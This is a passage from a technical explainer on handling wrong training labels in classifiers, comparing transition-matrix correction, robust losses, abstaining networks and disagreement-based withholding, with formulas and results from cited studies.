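Cleaning can also miss the most harmful errors. Once a network has learned to predict "horse" for a cluster of deer mislabelled as horses, its predictions match the labels, so neither method is likely to flag these images.

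### Undoing the noise with a transition matrix

Correction keeps every example and adjusts the probabilities. Take two classes, 0 and 1. Let a be the chance that an example of class 0 is recorded as 1, and b the chance of the opposite error. A network trained on the recorded labels ideally learns

noisy p(1) = a + (1 − a − b) × p(1)

and solving for the clean probability gives

p(1) = [noisy p(1) − a] / (1 − a − b)

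In the earlier example, 30% of class 0 was recorded as class 1, so a is 0.3 and b is 0. This reversed the order of two predictions, and the correction restores it:

| Predicted class | Noisy p(1) | Noisy confidence | Corrected p(1) | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.335 | 0.665 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With more classes, the same calculation uses the inverse of the transition matrix.

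Uniform noise leaves the order of confidences intact, so the correction can't improve the AUROC in this case, but it does restore the scale that Chow's rule requires.

The divisor, 1 − a − b, is the determinant of the matrix. As it approaches zero, the matrix becomes nearly singular, meaning both classes produce almost the same mixture of labels. If the network's estimate of the noisy probability is off by 0.05, the corrected probability is off by 0.06 when a and b are both 10%, but by 0.50 when both are 45%. When both are 50%, the formula divides by zero.

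This magnification is bad for fixed thresholds, but it doesn't change the ranking because it stretches the gaps between predictions equally. A mistake in the matrix can change the ranking. If a developer estimates a as 0.20 when it is 0.30, the corrected confidences in the table become 0.831 and 0.825, almost a tie. With an estimate of 0.15, they become 0.78 and 0.84, and the order is wrong again.

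Developers can also build the correction into the training loss. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* tested this on five medical datasets, using the true noise rates. When 40% of the intensive care patients who died were labeled as survivors, correction reduced the error in predicting deaths from 33.2% to 19.4% for a logistic regression and from 24.0% to 18.9% for a neural network, measured against the true labels of the training patients. Large gains are plausible with such unequal noise, because even an ideal model trained without correction would predict "survives" for every patient whose true risk of death is below 83%. The study did not report whether the corrected probabilities were better at ranking predictions by their chance of being wrong.

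### Estimating the matrix from noisy labels

The standard way to estimate the matrix is to look for an anchor point, an example that certainly belongs to a given class. If a picture is certainly a cat and the network gives it noisy probabilities of 0.80 for "cat", 0.18 for "dog" and 0.02 for "car", those are the estimated chances that a cat gets each label. The weakness of this method is that the estimates for each class depend entirely on the network's probabilities for one example.

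De Juan and colleagues replace the single example with a group chosen by selective classification. For each class, they train a rule that accepts at least a minimum share of the inputs and keeps the share of accepted inputs with any other recorded label as low as possible. They then count the recorded labels among the accepted inputs. If the rule for cats accepts 500 pictures and their labels are 400 "cat", 90 "dog" and 10 "car", the estimates are again 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Accepting too few pictures makes the counts unreliable, while accepting too many lets in other animals.

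They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate for a class is off by more than

C × (R + ε) + √[2 ln(K/δ) / m]

Here K is the number of classes and m is the number of accepted examples. R is the smallest share of other classes that any rule could achieve at the minimum coverage, and ε is how far the learned rule falls short of the best one, measured on recorded labels. The constant C depends on the noise:

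C = 2 / (chance that the class gets its own label − highest chance that another class gets that label)

For ten classes and 20% uniform noise, C is 2/(0.80 − 0.022), or 2.6. If 45% of each class's examples instead carry the label of one neighbouring class, C is 2/(0.55 − 0.45), or 20. An R + ε of 1% then contributes 0.20 to the bound, compared with 0.026 under the uniform noise. The second term is also large, at 0.19 for 300 accepted examples, ten classes and δ = 0.05.

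The measured errors were much smaller. De Juan and colleagues tested two versions, one that sets a threshold on a classifier's score and one that trains classifiers with different costs for rejecting an input. These are the average errors per matrix entry, using neural networks for the images and random forests, which combine many decision trees, for the letters and satellite data:

| Data and noise | Anchor points | Threshold version | Cost version |
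|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% to one class | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Handwritten digits, 20% uniform | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Handwritten digits, 45% to one class | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Letters, 20% uniform | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Letters, 45% to one class | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Satellite data, 20% uniform | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
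| Satellite data, 45% to one class | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

The cost version was best or tied for best in five of the eight rows, but it took up to 43 times as long as the threshold version. A low average error over all entries can also include serious errors in a few of them. With 45% noise, 80 of the 100 entries for CIFAR-10 have a true value of zero. If all of the average error of 0.015 came from the other 20, those would be off by 0.075 on average, and the entries for the correct label and the most common wrong one differ by only 0.10.

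De Juan and colleagues measured the error in the matrix but did not test a filter that uses it. Their method also assumes that noise depends only on the class. It counts labels on the clearest examples, so if annotators mislabel 5% of clear cats and 40% of blurry ones, it will estimate a noise rate close to 5%. The correction would then be too weak for the blurry pictures. Penso found with chest X-rays that using a bad estimate can be worse than using none.

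### Losses that limit the effect of wrong labels

Robust losses reduce the influence of labels that the network finds implausible. A common one is generalised cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability of the recorded class and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Near q = 0 it behaves like the usual loss, and at q = 1 it is equivalent to mean absolute error. An example now pushes up its recorded class with a strength of p^q × (1 − p), instead of 1 − p. For a clear cat under 40% uniform noise, q = 0.7 reduces the push from a "dog" label from 0.96 to 0.11, and the push from a correct label only from 0.40 to 0.28.

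With unlimited data, this loss makes each probability proportional to the noisy label frequency raised to the power 1/(1 − q). Temperature scaling with T = 1 − q transforms the noisy probabilities in the same way. At q = 0.7, confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.998 for the clear cat, and from 0.35 to 0.64 for a picture that is 55% likely to be a cat and 45% likely to be a dog. This removes the flattening but leaves the two predictions in the same order, as it always does with two classes. A robust loss can therefore improve the ranking mainly by slowing memorisation, and studies that report only accuracy don't show whether it does.

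Self-adaptive training has a similar aim. It gradually replaces each recorded label with a running average of the label and the network's own predictions. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) applies the method to noisy labels and to selective classification. A longer version, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), reports a 3% improvement over ordinary training on ImageNet with 40% label noise. Both papers present selective classification as a separate application, so the gain on noisy labels is evidence that the method improves accuracy, not that it improves the filter.

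### Training a network to abstain

A deep abstaining classifier has an extra output for "no answer", which it can already use during training. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, use this loss:

(1 − s) × L + α × ln[1/(1 − s)]

Here s is the probability of abstaining, L is the usual loss computed on the remaining probabilities, and α sets the penalty for abstaining. For a given L, the total loss is lowest at s = 1 − α/L if L > α, and at s = 0 otherwise. The network therefore abstains on inputs whose labels it can't predict well.

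In one experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues put a smudge on 10% of the training images and gave them random labels from ten classes. Without memorisation, the average loss on smudged images can't fall below ln 10, or 2.3, so at α = 1 the ideal abstention probability is 0.57 for a smudged image and close to zero for a clear image without a smudge. The trained network learned to abstain on smudged test images and almost no others.

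Uniform noise gives the network no such clue. Among 100 similar cat pictures, 40 of them mislabelled, the average loss is 1.55 and the ideal abstention probability is 0.36 for every picture. The network can't distinguish the 40 mislabelled pictures from the rest unless it memorises them.

A second experiment comes closest to showing better separation. Thulasidasan and colleagues gave every monkey image in the training set a random label. An ideal network would give all ten classes about equal probability for a monkey, and an ordinary filter would withhold the prediction. The ordinary network instead made many of its monkey predictions with confidence above 0.9, and most of those were wrong. The abstaining network abstained on about 80% of the test monkeys. Over the whole test set, its risk–coverage curve was slightly but consistently better than the ordinary network's. In the smudge experiment,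 however, the two curves were close.

With long enough training, a network that can abstain still memorises the random labels and stops abstaining. Thulasidasan and colleagues choose the stopping point with a validation set that they assume is clean, although they also say the method doesn't need a trusted dataset.

For uniform noise, they use the classifier to clean the data. They stop at the best validation epoch, remove the training examples whose recorded label the network still gets wrong, and train an ordinary network on the rest. These are accuracies with 40% uniform noise for a ResNet-34, a deep image network:

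| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4% | 62.9% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1% | 61.8% |
| Correction with the true matrix | 85.1% | 54.7% |
| Correction with an estimated matrix | 83.3% | 31.1% |
| Cleaning with the abstaining classifier | 90.7% | 66.9% |
| Removing exactly the wrong labels | 91.0% | 73.9% |

The figures for the robust loss and the corrections come from another team's experiments, so small differences mean little. Matrix correction helped with the unequal noise in the medical data but not with the uniform noise here, which still makes sense because uniform noise leaves the most likely class unchanged.

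The gap between the last two rows on CIFAR-100 shows how much imperfect cleaning can reduce accuracy. With a larger network, the method removed 57% of the training data and left only 1% noise in the rest, so it must have discarded nearly three in ten of the correctly labelled images. Accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 76.2% for perfect cleaning. Cleaning after the smudge experiment also improved the risk–coverage curve, but higher accuracy could explain that without any change in the ranking.

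Later work extends abstention to other tasks and losses. In *RISAN*, Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) train two-class networks with a reject option and report that they resist label noise. In *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026) train networks to outline instruments and anatomy in surgical images. They penalise the network for abstaining at a rate above or below the estimated noise rate. With 25% noise, their best version scored 5.35 percentage points higher on overlap with the true outlines than the same loss without abstention. That version assigns one abstention probability to each class in an image, so it can't show which pixels are wrong.

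### Withholding predictions that depend on the noise

Nagaraj and colleagues propose a different uncertainty score in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*. They assume a noise model, use it to generate many plausible versions of the clean labels, and train a model on each. If the models disagree about a patient, the prediction depends on which labels were wrong, and the system can withhold it.

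In the main test, every positive label was correct, but 20% of the true positives were labeled negative. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are truly positive. Then 600 patients have a negative label, and 100 of those labels are wrong. Each plausible version of the data changes a random sixth of the 600 labels to positive. About 17 of these changes correct an error and 83 create a new one, so each version contains about 167 wrong labels instead of the original 100.

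This can still help, because the errors are now balanced. About 83 positives are labeled negative and 83 negatives are labeled positive, which amounts to 17% uniform noise and no longer distorts the ideal order of confidences. Some of the benefit of retraining may therefore come from balancing the errors rather than from measuring disagreement.

The 6.6% reduction in error mentioned earlier, compared with filtering on ordinary confidence, comes from the main test, on intensive-care patients with a dangerous heart condition. The paper doesn't specify whether the figure is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. It is probably the latter, because elsewhere the paper describes a fall from 33.2% to 19.4% as "over 13%". If the error with ordinary confidence were 20%, a fall of 6.6 points would bring it to 13.4%, while a relative fall of 6.6% would bring it only to 18.7%.

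The comparison is also uneven because the score in this test, ambiguity, requires a noisy label for every test patient, which ordinary confidence doesn't use. Ambiguity counts how often the models' predictions differ from plausible versions of that label. The model trained on noisy labels was wrong for about 25% of its training patients. If the test patients' labels were as noisy as the training labels, only about 10% of them were wrong, so using them as the answer could be more accurate than using the model's predictions.

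A second score, which needs no test labels, measures how often the retrained models disagree with the original one. Nagaraj and colleagues tested it on 992 experiments to find enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. When each score was used to withhold 20% of the predictions, the share of successful experiments among those selected was 10.7% higher with disagreement than with ordinary confidence. This is fairer evidence for the method, though the recorded outcomes are noisy. The noise model is also doubtful, because it treats each experiment's p-value as its chance of a false positive, but the significance cut-off sets that chance.

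The same approach can clean training data. When 40% of positives were mislabelled, removing the most ambiguous fifth of the training examples gave 14.9% lower test error than removing those with the lowest confidence. Both uses require a correct noise model, and retraining a large network many times takes a lot of compute.

### Choosing a remedy by where the errors are

The choice of method for handling wrong training labels depends on the pattern of errors. If the noise is uniform, a new threshold, early stopping and more data address the main problems, and a noise transition matrix can't improve the ranking of predictions by uncertainty. A good matrix can improve that ranking if some classes have more errors than others. An abstaining classifier suits errors that occur alongside a visible feature, such as one scanner's image quality. None of these methods reliably fixes a cluster of similar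 images that annotators consistently mislabeled. Those images need new labels from someone who doesn't make the same mistake.

If only the test labels are wrong, retraining doesn't help. Checking only the apparent errors takes much less work than relabelling the whole test set. In the earlier example with 1,000 predictions and 5% noise, an expert who checked only the 144 predictions counted as wrong would recover almost the exact AUROC, because fewer than one real error was among the rest. This fails if the network and the annotators make the same mistakes.

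Wrong input labels need a remedy that works on each new case, such as a second, independent reading. In the earlier example, a label bit that decides between two equally likely attack stages is wrong 20% of the time, which left the AUROC at 0.5. If a second reader has the same error rate, the two agree in 68% of cases. Withholding the cases where they disagree cuts the remaining error rate from 20% to 5.9%, and using disagreement as the uncertainty score gives an AUROC of 0.80. The readers must make independent errors, so running the same program twice on the same log wouldn't help.

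### What a small verified set makes possible

A few hundred carefully checked labels can help decide when to stop training, provide the clean validation set that the abstaining classifier needs, or replace an estimated matrix with a direct count. If an expert checks the recorded labels of 100 true cats and 80 are right, the estimated probability that a cat is labeled correctly is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.04.

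Expert labels are especially useful for checking a filter. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the selective risk is below 1%. The answers must not have been used to choose the threshold.

Measuring the AUROC takes more labels because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of errors in the sample. A random sample of 500 predictions from a classifier that is 95% accurate contains only about 25 errors. An AUROC of 0.85 then has a standard error of about 0.05, so the sample could be used to detect a drop to 0.65 but not to 0.80. The sample also has to include confident predictions that match the recorded label, since these can include mistakes that the network shares with the annotators.
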